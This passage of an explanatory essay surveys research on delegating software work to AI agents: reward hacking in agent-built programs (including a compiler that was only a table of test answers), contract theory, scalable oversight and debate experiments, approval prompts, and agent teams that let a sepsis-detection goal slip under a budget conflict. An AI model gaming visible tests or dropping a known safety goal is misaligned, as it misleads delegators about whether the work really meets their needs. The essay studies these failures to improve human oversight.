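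Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", meaning that an agent does well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. Deliberate tricks like the table were rare, although the term suggests cheating. Most gaps came from features that didn't work together or from unusual cases that the program handled badly. A delegator who sees only the test results can't tell a program with these faults from a sound one.

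Adding visible tests helped only sometimes. When the researchers added tests of combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points.

They also tested the compiler that Carlini's agents built. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, and nearly all the difference came from invalid programs. For instance, it accepted a program that defines the same variable twice in one place, which a C compiler should reject. It had passed a large test suite from GCC, which checks that valid programs work but not that the compiler rejects invalid ones.

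### How people fill the gaps in contracts

Incomplete instructions pose a problem that lawyers and economists have long studied in contracts. A complete contract would say what each party must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that people can almost never write one, and that the goals they give AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons. People can't think of every case, covering more cases takes effort, and some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or verify. They may also leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later.

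One of their examples is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, and the seller doesn't mean to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop.

In another example, someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase anyway. She could lose money or her reputation if she broke it, and she would probably feel bad. Shared norms supply the missing term, and a court can settle a dispute about it. A robot whose only goal is to move boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need to learn how a community would judge an action in its context. A fixed list of rules wouldn't be enough, since breaking the vase might be right if the boxes held urgently needed medical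 equipment.

They were writing about systems that pursue a numerical reward. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which have learned much about human norms from text. A current agent would probably avoid the vase. But norms help only where members of a community would fill a gap in the same way. An agent can't work out from norms which server a user means by "the old one", or whether one company counts a refunded invoice as paid. It could follow a norm of asking before deleting anything, but the agents in UnderSpecBench often didn't ask.

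Contract theory also helps explain the compiler that was only a table of answers. When only some parts of a job are easy to measure, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the best contract may reward the measurable parts less strongly. Someone delegating to an agent could likewise avoid choosing between versions of a program by their scores on the visible tests alone.

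### Can non-experts supervise a more knowledgeable system?

Research on scalable oversight tests whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the standard experiment, which goes back to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, non-experts guide a model and experts judge the results. Researchers call it sandwiching, because the model does the task better than the non-experts but less reliably than the experts. The experts give no help before they judge, so a supervision method that works here might also work when no expert is available.

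The early test by Bowman and colleagues was a simplified version with multiple-choice questions. On specialised exam questions, people alone got 57% right, the model got at most 66%, and people using the model got 75%. The researchers put expert performance at about 90%. However, participants saw the correct answer after each question, which rarely happens in real delegation. The researchers also excluded two of the ten participants from the results for doing far better than the others without help.

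*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these results and found a less encouraging explanation. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well mainly by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

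Recchia and colleagues also ran their own experiments, in which participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Neither of the two methods they tested had an overall advantage, though reading arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In the second experiment, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, has had better results with human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single adviser that argued for one assigned answer didn't help. With weighted voting among several judges, accuracy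 rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These gains are real but leave a lot of room for error. The judges chose between two statements, so random guessing would be right half the time. They started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

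Better models may make supervision harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four kinds of oversight, all of which succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

Sandwiching also works only when someone else knows the right answer. A security specialist could settle whether strangers can download the manager's records, but no outside expert can say whether she wants refunded customers on her list. Zhou and colleagues designed their small questions to draw out such preferences, and they say their system isn't meant for safety-critical work, which needs expert oversight.

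### Which remedies still need an expert

Default limits on permissions can prevent mistakes that nobody foresaw, because they rule out whole classes of action. An agent that can open only the reporting database can't slow down the live one, even if the manager forgot to forbid it. Ji and colleagues suggest enforcing such limits in the operating system, so that they hold even if the model and harness both fail.

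In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) argues that companies can control agents with the access limits and enforced coding conventions they already use for large engineering teams. In his experiment, a small model looked for 11 backdoors that he had hidden in a program. It found six in unconstrained code and ten when the code followed strict conventions and the model had a tool for consulting the documentation. This large difference comes from a very small test.

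An expert has to choose the limits, but can do so once for many delegators. A company that sells an app-building agent could make all customer records private by default, which would protect a manager who never thought about strangers seeing them. Limits don't help with bad decisions that fall within them, such as putting refunded customers on a list.

The value of requiring approval before irreversible steps depends on how well the approver understands them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to decide in practice. A manager who has to approve a database command she can't read has only formal authority. Frequent requests may also turn approval into a habit. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions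 may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it suggests most prompts interrupt people for little benefit.

Fewer and clearer approval requests should work better. In *Hedwig*'s (2026) survey of 21 experienced coding-agent users, 11 preferred check-ins at important milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Since the agents in UnderSpecBench hardly responded to possible damage, the harness should probably decide which steps need approval.

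The request can also describe the consequence instead of the command. The manager can answer "This will permanently delete 4,200 customer records. Continue?" without an expert. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* similarly suggests that agents should present their work in a form that suits the task and the user, such as showing a web page instead of its code. The manager would still need an expert for a step whose consequences are technical, such as changing how the app encrypts its data.

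Independent review needs the most expertise, and agents produce more code than people can read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly code changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers because they are badly placed to catch subtle errors in long, plausible code. This may be right for coding errors, but an agent that reviews a program against an incomplete request lacks the same information as the agent that wrote it.

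*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studies a compromise in which people review the cases that AI raters are least confident about. That wouldn't catch a missing rule either, because the AI has no reason to be unsure about a rule it has never seen. The reviewer has to know what the specification leaves out. The manager's colleague could review refunds even if he can't read code, but exposed records would need someone who understands security.

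The last remedy is a written safety specification that every agent on a job receives. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with teams of Claude agents. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. That would cost $108,000, more than the $100,000 budget, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

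Teams tended to sacrifice safety more than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team of one manager and eight programmers than for one agent working alone. The team's members kept to their own parts of the program and were less likely to test it as a whole or to fix a danger they noticed. The gap isn't a fixed property of the model, since it was only 3 points on a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation.

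Having the manager agent write a safety specification raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 15 percentage points on average across models. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program raised it by 26, and doing both raised it by 32. The specification seemed to make agents more cautious within their own parts of the program, while the agent responsible for safety made sure someone tested the whole program. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

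An agent wrote the safety specification in these experiments, so a delegator doesn't need an expert to draft one. However, the researchers had already stated the safety goal and told the agents that a missed case would be fatal. The results show how to keep a team from neglecting a goal it knows about, which is easier than discovering one the delegator left out. An agent drafting a safety specification for the records app might well add a rule about strangers, because programmers commonly know to protect customer data. But it couldn't know that the manager had once promised a customer that his home address would stay out of the system.
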